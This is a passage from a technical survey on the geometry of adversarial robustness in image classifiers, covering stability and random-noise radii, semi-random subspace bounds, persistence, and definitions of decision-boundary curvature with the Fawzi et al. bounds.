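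Zhang and colleagues therefore used a separate generator for each class and derived a new limit for classifiers with a given minimum risk. For generated images of ten ImageNet classes, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the new limit allows 81.8% to keep a correct label under any perturbation of length 2.0. Their best adversarially trained network reached 49.1%. Sampling tends to underestimate L, and a larger L would raise the limit, so the theory doesn't explain the networks' poor results on these generated images. Zhang and colleagues also found that the networks withstood perturbations far better when the perturbed image had to be one that the generator could produce, which suggests that much of their weakness is to inputs unlike any real image.

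Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if an accurate classifier exists that is stable to perturbations up to length ε, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This condition isn't sufficient, because two classes might share the same small region. If the classes have small regions that are also mostly more than 2ε apart, a good classifier exists, which assigns each class its own region plus a margin of ε. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which assume data spread fairly evenly over the space. Pal and colleagues prove only that the classifier exists, so whether training would find it remains open, as it did for the quadratic classifiers of 2015.

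Real image classes seem to occupy tiny volumes. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, enclosed each class of three image collections in a box and tracked the box's volume as resolution rose. The volumes shrank at least exponentially with the number of dimensions. When the group put its estimates into a related impossibility theorem, for data spread over a cube, the lower bound on the share of vulnerable images was negative, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The boxes may be too small, since the method needed dozens of altered copies of each photograph to have enough data, but they would have to be far larger for the theorem to guarantee any vulnerable images.

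Yet the networks became easier to fool at higher resolution, as measured by the mean squared change per pixel value. On photographs of vegetable seeds, 90% of attacks on an adversarially trained EfficientNet succeeded with a change of 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 by 64 pixels, but only 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 by 400. The larger images have 39 times as many pixel values, so the ℓ2 length of the change rose slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.2, while the length of the images themselves grew about sixfold. The radius therefore shrank relative to the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether this is due to the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

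## Random noise against worst-case noise

The stability radius is the distance to the decision boundary in the direction where the boundary is closest. In most other directions the boundary is much farther away, which is why random noise does so much less harm than an adversarial perturbation. For linear classifiers, the ratio between the sizes of random and adversarial noise needed to change the output follows from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres and grows as the square root of the number of input dimensions.

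### The random-noise radius

In their 2015 paper, Fawzi and colleagues defined a second radius for two-class problems. Choose a tolerated failure rate ε, for instance 0.01, and add to the input x a vector n with length η and a uniformly random direction. The random-noise radius is the largest η at which the answer changes with probability at most ε:

Δ_ε(x) = max η subject to P(answer(x + n) ≠ answer(x)) ≤ ε.

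No perturbation shorter than the stability radius Δ(x) changes the classifier's answer. The random-noise radius allows the answer to change in up to a share ε of all directions, so it can't be smaller than Δ(x). For a linear classifier, the two radii are equal when ε is zero.

The definition considers one sphere at a time, which can give odd results for nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a classifier assigns one class to a few small pockets of the input space and the other class to everything else. A very large sphere around an input outside the pockets almost entirely misses them, so the random-noise radius is infinite even if a pocket lies close to the input. SVMs with an RBF kernel often have this form, so Fawzi and colleagues left them out of their noise measurements.

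### Why a random direction rarely leads to the boundary

Let v be a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The squares of its components add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. The component of v along any fixed direction therefore has a typical size of 1/√d. With d = 2,500 this is 0.02, or an angle of about 89 degrees, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance.

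If the boundary is flat and lies at distance Δ from the input, noise of length η in direction v moves the input towards the boundary by ηv₁, where v₁ is the component of v perpendicular to the boundary. The answer changes if ηv₁ ≥ Δ. Since v₁ is typically about 1/√d in size, η has to be around √d·Δ, and even then half of all directions lead away from the boundary.

An exact statement requires the probability that v₁ exceeds t = Δ/η. This is the share of the sphere's surface that lies in a cap, and Fawzi and colleagues derived limits on it from known estimates:

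(1/12)(1 − t²)^d ≤ P(v₁ ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−t²d/2).

The right-hand side equals ε when η = √d·Δ/√(2 ln(2/ε)), so the random-noise radius is at least this long. Setting the left-hand side equal to ε gives an upper limit. The result is Theorem 5.3, which holds for every ε below 1/12:

√d/√(2 ln(2/ε)) ≤ Δ_ε/Δ ≤ 1/√(1 − (12ε)^(1/d)).

The upper limit is at most √d/√(1 − 12ε), so both limits grow as √d. For a linear classifier, the ratio is the same at every input, so the limits also apply to the ratio of the average radii.

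At ε = 0.01 the lower limit is 0.307√d. For d = 2,500, the random-noise radius is therefore between 15 and about 34 times the stability radius. When d is large, √d·v₁ is nearly standard normal, which gives a sharper estimate of the ratio, √d/z, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. For ε = 0.01, z is 2.33 and the ratio is about 21. A stricter tolerance doesn't shorten the random-noise radius much, because the lower limit depends on ε only through the square root of a logarithm. If the answer may change only once in a million trials, the random-noise radius at d = 2,500 is still at least nine times the stability radius.

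For 50-by-50-pixel images with a single line, a uniform change of 0.002 per pixel flips the linear classifier's answer, but random noise causes a 1% failure rate only when the typical change is about 0.04 per pixel.

### The ratio on digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues also measured random-noise radii for their SVMs on the digits and photographs. They drew 500 random vectors per training image at each noise length and searched for the largest length at which no more than 1% of the vectors changed the classification. The digits have 784 dimensions and the colour photographs have 3,072.

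| SVM and task | Stability radius | Random-noise radius | Ratio | Limits for linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, digits | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 9 to 19 |
| Degree 2, digits | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 | – |
| Degree 3, digits | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 | – |
| Linear, photographs | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 | 17 to 38 |
| Degree 2, photographs | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 | – |
| Degree 3, photographs | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 | – |

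Both linear ratios are well within the limits and very close to the values from the normal approximation, 12.0 and 23.8. However, the published radii have too few digits for a fine comparison, because a stability radius that rounds to 0.04 is compatible with any ratio from about 21 to 27. The polynomial SVMs have similar ratios even though the theorem doesn't cover them. In 2016 Fawzi and colleagues extended the √d factor to boundaries with limited curvature.

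The random-noise radii are surprisingly large. All the images have length 1, so the linear SVMs tolerate random noise about as long as the image. This noise is longer than the average step from one class to the other (0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs), but almost no random step points toward the other class.

The digit classifier has twice the stability radius of the photograph classifier, but a comparison based on random noise alone would rate the two linear classifiers as equally robust. The photographs have about four times as many dimensions, which doubles the ratio of tolerated random noise to stability radius and cancels the difference.

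### Worst-case noise in a random subspace

Semi-random noise, which Fawzi and colleagues introduced in their 2016 paper, lies between these two extremes. It is the shortest perturbation that changes the answer within a random m-dimensional subspace S, and its length is written Δ_S. When m = d, S includes all directions, so Δ_S is the stability radius. When m = 1, the perturbation must lie along one random line through the input, in either direction.

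The case m = 1 models random noise slightly differently from the 2015 paper. Δ_S varies from one random line to the next, whereas Δ_ε is fixed for each input. For a flat boundary in many dimensions, half of all random lines reach the boundary within a distance of about 1.5√d·Δ.

For a linear score with weight vector w, a perturbation in S can use only the part of w that lies in S, its projection P_S w. The flat-boundary formula then gives

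Δ_S/Δ = ‖w‖/‖P_S w‖.

A random m-dimensional subspace captures on average a share m/d of a vector's squared length, so the ratio is about √(d/m). Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper makes this precise for an affine classifier with L classes. With probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)δ,

√ζ₁·√(d/m) ≤ Δ_S/Δ ≤ √ζ₂·√(d/m), where

ζ₁ = 1/(1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m) and

ζ₂ = 1/max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m)))).

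The proof splits the problem into two-class problems, each between the chosen class and one rival. The upper limit depends only on the nearest rival, since reaching its boundary already changes the answer. The lower limit requires that no rival be unexpectedly easy to reach, so the chance of failure adds up over all L classes.

The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and δ, and both approach 1 as m grows. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of δ = 0.05, for which both constants lie between 0.8 and 1.3 when m is at least 250. This δ is too large for a problem with ten classes, because the guaranteed probability, 1 − 22 × 0.05, is negative. With δ = 0.002 the guaranteed probability is about 96%, and at m = 250 the ratio lies between 14% below and 21% above √(d/m). For m = 1 the limits are necessarily much further apart, because a random line may run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it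 only very far away.

Because of the square root, an attacker needs few dimensions. If m is 1% of d, the shortest perturbation in the subspace is only about 10 times as long as the smallest perturbation overall. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 dimensions, so the factor is about 388 (√d) for a single random direction, compared with about 10 for a random subspace of 1,505 dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues point out that a perturbation ten times the minimum may still be invisible in a complex image.

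A random subspace is different from a random 1% of the pixels, since nearly every vector in the subspace changes all the pixels a little. If an attacker can change only certain pixels, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label depends on the weights at those pixels. If 1% of the pixels hold a quarter of the squared length of w, an attacker limited to them needs a perturbation 2 times as large as the unrestricted minimum, instead of 10 times as large for a random subspace of the same dimension.

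### Other kinds of noise

Real noise need not be equally likely in all directions. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) studied noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ_p ball, for any p from 1 to infinity. They also studied Gaussian noise with an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ, which can describe correlations between neighbouring pixels. For linear classifiers, they determined the tolerated noise level up to constant factors. This level is again about √d times the distance to the boundary, provided that the weight vector is random.

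Gaussian noise with covariance Σ changes a linear score with weights w by a normally distributed amount with variance wᵀΣw. If w points in a random direction, this variance is typically ‖w‖²/d times the average squared length of the noise, and the factor √d follows as before. But if Σ concentrates the noise along w, the noise pushes directly towards or away from the boundary, and the advantage of high dimension disappears.

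The same can happen with noise from an ℓ∞ ball, where every pixel changes independently by up to a. Worst-case noise lowers the score by a‖w‖₁, while random noise changes it with a standard deviation of a‖w‖₂/√3. If the weights are spread over many pixels, ‖w‖₁ is of the order of √d·‖w‖₂, so random noise is comparatively harmless. But the two norms are equal when a single pixel has all the weight, and random noise then does almost as much damage as the worst case. High dimension therefore reduces the effect of random noise only if the classifier's sensitivity isn't concentrated where the noise is.

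How much accuracy a model loses by being robust also depends on which kind of noise it must withstand. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares the two requirements for linear regression with normally distributed inputs. The gap between robust and ordinary performance vanishes as the dimension grows if the model may fail on a fixed positive share of perturbations, but not if it must withstand the worst case.

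### What random testing can detect

A natural way to test a classifier is to add random noise to an input many times and check whether the answer changes. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, showed how easily such a test can miss an adversarial perturbation. For a flat boundary at distance Δ, and noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius kΔ, they proved that

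P(answer changes) ≤ ½(1 − 1/k²)^(d/2).

For images with 3,072 dimensions, random noise five times as long as the stability radius changes the answer with a probability of at most 3 × 10⁻²⁸. At ten times the radius, the probability is at most 10⁻⁷.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that the number of samples a tester needs grows exponentially with the dimension d, assuming that k stays fixed. Theorem 5.3 implies that if the noise length instead grows as √d·Δ, the answer changes in a constant share of trials. With 2,000 trials in 3,072 dimensions, a tester can expect about one change once the noise is 17 times as long as the stability radius. Noise of that length reveals the boundary, though it may distort the image severely.

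Sutton and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network for each pair of classes in three image collections and also used two existing ImageNet networks. They attacked each correctly classified image along the gradient of the loss, trying 256 lengths up to an ℓ2 length of 5. They then added 2,000 random perturbations to every image on which the attack succeeded, drawing them from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length. The table gives results on test images, and its first three rows are medians over selected pairs of classes. An image counts as changed if even one of the 2,000 perturbations changed its class.

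| Data | Attack succeeded | Changed by noise, 2 times the attack | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Even among the changed images, most individual perturbations had no effect. For one photograph of a cat, an attack of length 1.94 changed the answer to "aeroplane", but only 83 of 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long changed the answer at all. For a photograph of an aeroplane, the number was 4.

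Still, random noise changed far more answers than the flat-boundary formula predicts. At five times the true radius, noise should almost never change the class of a CIFAR-10 image in 2,000 trials, yet 2.6% of the images changed class. One reason is that the attack searches along a single gradient direction and can overestimate the radius. On some tasks, a few images changed class under noise no longer than the attack, so their boundary was nearer than the attack had indicated. Bends in the boundary may also have contributed. The experiment confirms that random noise is much less harmful than an attack, but it is not a close test of the formula.

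Sutton and colleagues also consider two classes that fill the two halves of a ball, with a flat boundary between them. If a gap of fixed width separates the halves, the probability that random noise changes an answer falls exponentially with the dimension d. Without a gap, this probability stays above a positive constant, because most points in a high-dimensional half-ball lie within a distance of order 1/√d from the flat face. Multiplying this distance by √d gives a random-noise radius that does not grow with the dimension. Random noise therefore makes instability easy to detect when a classifier's stability radius shrinks as fast as 1/√d, but harder to detect when the radius is small and fixed.

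Adding noise during training did not solve the problem either. Sutton and colleagues retrained nine of the CIFAR-10 networks with random changes of up to 0.5 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Test accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. The median share of images open to attack rose from 90% to 98%. The average length of a successful attack increased on five tasks and decreased on four.

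A passed test does establish something about random noise. If none of 2,000 trials changes the answer, the failure rate at that noise length is below 0.15% with 95% confidence, which is useful when the noise in practice has the same distribution as the noise in the test. For a boundary known to be flat, the test even gives a lower bound on the stability radius: in 3,072 dimensions, at least about a nineteenth of the noise length. For a boundary of unknown shape it gives no lower bound at all, because a narrow region of another class can reach almost to the input and still occupy too small a share of directions for 2,000 trials to find. (Randomized smoothing does obtain guaranteed radii from random noise, but for a new classifier that it builds by averaging over the noise.)

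### Persistence

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) defined a statistic for comparing individual inputs by their tolerance for random noise. They call an input (γ, σ)-stable if Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate leaves its class unchanged with probability at least γ. The input's γ-persistence is the largest σ for which it is stable at that σ and at every smaller one. Requiring stability at smaller values removes the 2015 definition's problem with distant spheres, because a nearby pocket of another class now counts even if larger noise would mostly miss it.

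Bell and colleagues usually set γ to 0.7 and estimated persistence by repeatedly halving an interval for σ. Setting γ close to 1 would bring persistence nearer to a worst-case measure, but the number of samples needed would rise steeply because changes of class become rare.

For a flat boundary, persistence is proportional to the stability radius. In any dimension, Gaussian noise moves the input towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, so the 0.7-persistence is about 1.9Δ. The factor √d appears in the length of the whole noise vector, which is about σ√d because σ measures the noise per coordinate.

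On trained networks, adversarial images usually had much lower persistence than natural ones. For the largest convolutional network on MNIST, average persistence was 0.79 for natural images and 0.09 for adversarial ones. On ImageNet photographs of goldfinches, the natural images were about 3 times as persistent as their adversarial versions for AlexNet and 13 times for VGG-16. The simplest networks on MNIST showed the opposite pattern. One strongly regularised single-layer network had an average persistence of 1.9 for natural images and 12.2 for adversarial ones, because the attacks had to change the images so much that the altered images lay deep inside the new class.

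Bell and colleagues also tracked persistence along the straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG-16 classified as an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped abruptly where the line crossed the decision boundary, whereas near a flat boundary it would shrink gradually to zero and then grow again at the same rate. Most noisy versions of images just before the crossing were still classified as goldfinches, but most noisy versions of images just after it were no longer classified as buntings, so the boundary there must bend around the adversarial region.

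## What curvature of a decision boundary means

Curvature measures how sharply a decision boundary bends. A flat boundary has the same orientation everywhere, so an input's distance to it largely determines how much noise it takes to change the classification. Researchers define curvature either locally, as the bending at a single point, or globally, for the whole boundary between two classes. The two definitions can give very different values for the same classifier.

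### The touching circle

The curvature of a plane curve at a point is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits the curve most closely there. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) describe this "osculating" circle as the one that shares the curve's position, velocity and acceleration at the point. A straight line has curvature 0. On the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4, used earlier as the DeepFool example, the curvature is 2 at the narrow ends (±2, 0) and 1/4 at the flatter sides (0, ±1).

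Curvature κ also measures how quickly a curve leaves its tangent line. After a short distance t along the tangent, the gap is about ½κt². For t = 0.2, the gap is about 0.04 at the ends of the ellipse and 0.005 at its sides.

Curvature has units of one over length, so its value depends on the scale of the inputs. Dividing all pixel values by 255 divides every distance by 255 and multiplies every curvature by 255. The product of curvature and stability radius stays the same, and the bounds for curved boundaries depend on this product.

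### The largest ball that fits

A boundary in d dimensions can bend differently in every direction and at every point. In their 2016 paper, Fawzi and colleagues reduced all of this to one number for each pair of classes i and j:

1. At a boundary point p, find the largest ball that touches the boundary at p and lies entirely in the region of class i.
2. Do the same in the region of class j, and call the smaller of the two radii q(p).
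3. Take the smallest value of q(p) over the whole boundary, or the limit that the values approach if there is no smallest one.
4. The curvature κ is one over this radius.

The curvature is κ = 1/inf q(p), where the infimum runs over all boundary points p. Both sides of the boundary matter because the largest possible touching ball can differ greatly in size between them. If the boundary is a sphere of radius R, a touching ball outside it can be arbitrarily large, but one inside can't have a radius above R.

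If the boundary is a hyperplane, balls of any size fit on both sides, so κ = 0.

If the boundary consists of several spheres of radius R, then κ = 1/R, provided that the gaps between the spheres are at least 2R wide. This is because a ball in the gap between two spheres has a radius of at most half the gap's width. With a narrower gap of width g, κ rises to 2/g, even though the spheres have not changed.

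The third case is a slab, in which one class occupies the space between two parallel planes a distance w apart and the other class occupies the rest. The largest ball inside the slab has radius w/2, so κ = 2/w even though both planes are flat. The definition therefore measures both how much the boundary bends and how much room is beside it. This is useful for studying noise, because noise can push an input that is close to one plane across the other, and a calculation based only on the nearest plane would miss this.

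Geometers call the radius 1/κ the reach of a surface. Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold*, define it as the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the surface. In the slab, a point midway between the planes has two nearest points, each w/2 away. Aamari and colleagues proved that a smooth, bounded surface without edges bends somewhere with a radius of curvature equal to the reach, has a bottleneck, or both. A bottleneck is a pair of surface points directly opposite each other on an empty ball whose radius is the reach. *Lower bounds for the reach and applications* (2025) also relates the reach to the smallest bottleneck and the smallest radius of curvature.

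A third cause is possible when a decision boundary extends to infinity. The curves x₂ = e^(−x₁) and x₂ = −e^(−x₁) bend gently everywhere, but the gap between them has no minimum because it shrinks toward zero as x₁ increases, so κ is infinite.

Because κ is a single number for the whole boundary, one narrow gap, perhaps far from any real image, can determine its value. κ is also difficult to approximate in high dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues did not estimate it for their networks and instead plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries.

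### Bending in one direction

The curvature of a decision boundary at a point p is defined separately for each direction u along the boundary. The plane through p that contains both u and the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, cuts the boundary in a curve. The curvature of that curve at p is the boundary's curvature in direction u. The plane has to contain the normal because a slanted cut exaggerates the bending, just as an off-centre cut through a sphere gives a smaller circle.

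The curvature follows from the derivatives of the score gap F = f_c − f_j, where c is the class of the input:

- ∇F is the gradient of F at p. It is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the input's side, where F is positive. Its length is ‖∇F‖, and n = ∇F/‖∇F‖ is the unit normal.
- u is a vector of length 1 that is tangent to the boundary, so ∇F·u = 0.
- H, the Hessian, is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of F at p. The number uᵀHu is the second derivative of F along the straight line through p in direction u.

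Move from p by a small distance t in direction u and then by a distance s along n. To second order, F changes by s‖∇F‖ + ½t²uᵀHu. The new point is on the boundary only if this change is zero, which gives s = −½t²uᵀHu/‖∇F‖. Since a curve with curvature κ departs from its tangent by ½κt²,

κ(u) = −uᵀHu / ‖∇F‖.

With this minus sign, curvature is positive when the boundary curves round the input. It is negative when the boundary bulges towards the input at the nearest point and falls away on either side. For an input inside a sphere of radius R, with F = R² − ‖x‖², the formula gives 1/R in every direction. For an input outside, F has the opposite sign and the curvature is −1/R. DeepFool started outside its ellipse, where the curvature at the nearest boundary point is about −0.75.

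Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, use the same convention and point out that under it, positive curvature at the boundary point nearest to an input can't exceed 1/Δ, where Δ is the stability radius. A sharper turn would bring the boundary inside the ball of radius Δ, which by definition contains no boundary points. Negative curvature has no such limit.

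Other papers differ on the sign of the curvature. Poole and colleagues leave out the minus sign, and their verbal description of positive curvature contradicts their formula. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, also leave it out, but in one algorithm they subtract the scores in the opposite order, which reverses the sign again. Their text describes the average curvature near natural images as negative, but their table lists it as positive for at least 94% of the images. The sign can therefore be interpreted only with the formula and the order of subtraction.

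### Principal curvatures and the shape operator

The shape operator combines the curvatures in all directions. *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) defines it as S(v) = −D_v n, where D_v n is the rate at which the unit normal n turns as a point moves along the surface in direction v. For a decision boundary it is the matrix

S = −PHP / ‖∇F‖, with P = I − nnᵀ.

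P removes the part of a vector that points along the normal. The eigenvectors of S within the boundary are the principal directions, which are perpendicular to one another, and the eigenvalues are the principal curvatures κ₁ ≥ κ₂ ≥ … ≥ κ_(d−1). The first is the largest curvature in any direction, the second is the largest in any direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The curvature in every other direction is a weighted average of them:

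κ(u) = Σ κ_i (u·e_i)²,

where e_i is the i-th principal direction.

When the inputs are colour photographs with 3,072 values, the decision boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. Their average, the mean curvature, is much easier to estimate than the full list, because one can average κ(u) over random tangent directions. But the mean can be close to zero even where the boundary curves sharply in some directions. If one principal curvature is 10 and the others are 0, the mean is about 0.003. On a saddle, positive and negative curvatures can cancel completely.

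This projected matrix gives the correct curvatures in directions along the boundary. It is d × d, so it has d eigenvalues, one more than the boundary has principal curvatures. The extra eigenvalue belongs to the normal direction and is always 0. Paiton and colleagues argue that the matrix gives wrong curvatures, and they instead describe the boundary locally as the graph of a function. They tested both methods on spheres of radius R, where every principal curvature should have size 1/R. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, the projected matrix had an average error of 0.1. Counting the extra eigenvalue as a curvature that should have been 1/R adds an average error of 1/(dR), which is 0.1 here and also matches the other reported errors. The version of the formula in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* does contain a mistake, because it builds P from ∇F instead of n, and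 the result is a projection only if the gradient has length 1.

No principal curvature can exceed the global κ in absolute value, since a ball larger than the touching circle would cross the boundary. But κ can be much larger than the principal curvatures. In the slab they are all 0, while κ = 2/w grows without limit as w shrinks.

### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 10 changes no answers and leaves the boundary where it was. It multiplies both H and ‖∇F‖ by 10, so κ(u) stays the same. Without the division by the gradient's length, the boundary would appear ten times more curved.

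Other changes to the score alter H in less obvious ways. An affine score gap F = w·x + b has a flat boundary and H = 0. The function e^F − 1 has the same sign as F everywhere, so its boundary is the same, but its Hessian on the boundary is wwᵀ. Any tangent direction u satisfies w·u = 0, so uᵀwwᵀu = 0 and the curvature is still zero. More generally, if g is a smooth increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g′(0) > 0, replacing F with g(F) leaves every principal curvature unchanged.

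Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, average the Hessian H over points near the boundary for many images and compute the eigenvectors of the average. The method finds directions that matter for many images at once, but its eigenvalues are not geometric curvatures. They grow with the scale of the scores, and they can include changes across the boundary as well as bending along it.

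### Corners and creases

Both definitions assume a smooth boundary, but the boundaries of classifiers with more than two classes usually have corners. Suppose three linear scores divide the plane into three equal sectors, so that the decision boundary is three rays meeting at 120 degrees. Within one sector, the largest ball that touches a ray at distance a from the corner has a radius of about 1.7a, which shrinks to zero as a does. The complete boundary therefore has infinite curvature, even though the classifier is linear.

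Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ separately for each pair of classes. For a linear classifier with classes A, B and C in the plane, the boundary between A and B is a full straight line, with κ = 0. Half of that line lies where C has the highest score, so that half isn't part of the actual decision boundary. In a nonlinear classifier, a sharp bend in such a part would raise κ without changing any classification.

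Even with only two classes, a decision boundary can have a corner. The quadratic classifier for images with a single line, f_quad = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), has a boundary made of two flat pieces that cross at right angles. All its principal curvatures are zero away from the crossing. At the crossing the gradient vanishes, so the local formula divides by zero, and the global κ is infinite.

ReLU networks have such problems throughout, because their boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at creases. H is zero on each piece and doesn't exist at the creases, so the local formula never measures any bending. *Manifolds of positive reach, differentiability, tangent variation, and attaining the reach* (2024) extends the theory of reach to sets that aren't smooth, using the reach of ever smaller pieces around a point in place of curvature. This local reach is zero at a crease, so even a slight crease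 makes the global κ infinite. The 2016 bounds therefore don't formally apply to ReLU networks, although Fawzi and colleagues tested them on two VGG networks, which use ReLUs.

A polygon with 1,000 equal sides around a circle of radius 1 turns by 0.36 degrees at each corner. Its local curvature is zero on every side and its global κ is infinite, but for most purposes the useful value is 1, the curvature of the circle. A finite difference can recover this value by dividing the change in the normal between two points by the distance h between them. With h = 0.1 the result is close to 1. With h = 0.0001 it is usually 0, but about 63 when a corner falls between the two points. The step has to be longer than the flat pieces and shorter than the bends of interest, so a finite-difference curvature should be reported with its step size.

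Another option is to replace the ReLUs with smoother units. Paiton and colleagues trained networks with exponential linear units (ELUs), which round off the ReLU's corner, and found little effect on accuracy. The standard ELU removes the creases, although its second derivative still jumps at zero. The measured curvature is then that of the smoother network, which may differ from that of a ReLU network trained on the same data.

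### Loss, weights and internal representations

Neural network researchers also use "curvature" for at least three other quantities. One is the curvature of the training loss as a function of the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces this curvature (*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, 2018).

The loss can be curved even when the boundary is flat. With the earlier score gap F = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the boundary is a straight line, but the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−F)) has a second derivative of 25/4 = 6.25 there in the direction (3, 4)/5. At the input (3, 4), where F = 20, the second derivative in that direction is only about 5 × 10⁻⁸, because the loss is almost constant there. Multiplying the scores by 10 would make the second derivative on the boundary 100 times larger without moving the boundary.

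The two curvatures are nevertheless related. At any point on a boundary of any shape, the second derivative of this loss along a tangent direction u is ½‖∇F‖κ(u). Reducing the curvature of the loss can therefore flatten the boundary, but it can also just make the scores less steep.

Weight-space curvature, often called sharpness, is the curvature of the loss as the network's weights vary and the data stay fixed. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats the loss as a height above the space of weights. Where the gradient with respect to the weights is zero, the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian are the principal curvatures of this surface. These curvatures can change even when the classifier doesn't. In a ReLU network, multiplying one hidden layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output and decision boundary unchanged.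 But second derivatives with respect to the parameters of the first of these layers shrink a hundredfold, and those with respect to the next layer's weights grow a hundredfold.

Representation curvature describes the path that a changing input traces through a network's internal activations, and does not involve a class boundary. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (2023), Harrington, DuTell and colleagues recorded a layer's activations for successive video frames and averaged the angle between each step and the next. This average is zero for a straight path, and for a smooth path it shrinks as the frame rate rises. They found that adversarially trained image-recognition networks had straighter paths than ordinary ones, but did not find this in networks that divide an image into regions.

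Poole and colleagues studied paths and decision boundaries in networks with random weights. When the weights were large enough, a circle of inputs became a path whose length grew exponentially with depth and whose curvature did not decrease. Some principal curvatures of the boundary, measured in the input space, also grew exponentially with depth. In the last hidden layer, the boundary is always flat because the final classifier is linear in that layer's activations.

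## Bounds for classifiers with curved boundaries

For a flat boundary, the shortest perturbation inside a random m-dimensional subspace is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest perturbation overall. Fawzi and colleagues (2016) proved that nearly the same ratio holds for a curved boundary if its radius of curvature is much larger than its distance from the input. They measured the ratio on four image networks and found it close to √(d/m) in all of them. They took this as a sign that the networks' boundaries have low curvature, but the theorem alone doesn't support that conclusion.

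### The theorem for two classes

Let c be the class of the input x and k any other class. Write Δ_k for the distance from x to the boundary between c and k, κ_k for that boundary's global curvature, and Δ_S,k for the length of the shortest perturbation inside a random subspace S that reaches it. Theorem 2 assumes that

κ_k Δ_k ≤ 0.2·m/(ζ₂d).

Then, with probability above 1 − 4δ over the choice of S,

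(1 − 0.625q)·√ζ₁·√(d/m) ≤ Δ_S,k/Δ_k ≤ (1 + 2.25q)·√ζ₂·√(d/m), where q = κ_k Δ_k ζ₂ d/m.

The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the same as in the affine theorem and approach 1 as m grows. The quantity q measures the effect of the boundary's curvature. For a flat boundary, q is zero and the limits reduce to the affine ones. The assumption amounts to q ≤ 0.2, and at q = 0.2 the two extra factors are 0.875 and 1.45.

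The factor d/m enters the condition because a perturbation confined to a small subspace moves mostly parallel to the boundary. To get Δ_k closer to the boundary, the perturbation may have to move √(ζ₂d/m)·Δ_k along it. Over a distance t, a boundary with curvature κ departs from its tangent plane by about ½κt², which is ½qΔ_k here. The condition therefore keeps the boundary within about 0.1Δ_k of its tangent plane over the whole distance the perturbation has to move along it.

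If m is d/100 and ζ₂ is close to 1, κ_kΔ_k can be at most 0.002, so the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 500 times its distance from the input. A spherical boundary one unit from an image would need a radius of at least 500 units.

### The proof

For the upper limit, let x* be the boundary point nearest to x. By the definition of κ, a ball of radius 1/κ fits inside the region of class k and touches the boundary at x*. Any perturbation that reaches this ball has reached class k, so the distance to the ball within S is at least as large as the distance to the boundary. An upper limit on the distance to the ball is therefore also an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, so a sphere can stand in for the boundary, whose shape is unknown.

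The next step compares the sphere with the plane that touches it at x*. The affine theorem bounds the length of the shortest perturbation in S that reaches this plane. The line from x to x* passes through the ball's centre, so the two-dimensional slice containing this line and the perturbation cuts the sphere in a circle of the same radius, R = 1/κ, and the plane in a tangent line. Elementary geometry then gives how much farther the circle is from x than the tangent line is, measured in a direction at an angle θ to the line from x to x*.

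With r as the distance from x to x*, the straight line is r/cos θ away. The distance r′ to the circle solves a quadratic equation, whose smaller root is

r′ = (R + r)cos θ − √((R + r)²cos²θ − 2Rr − r²).

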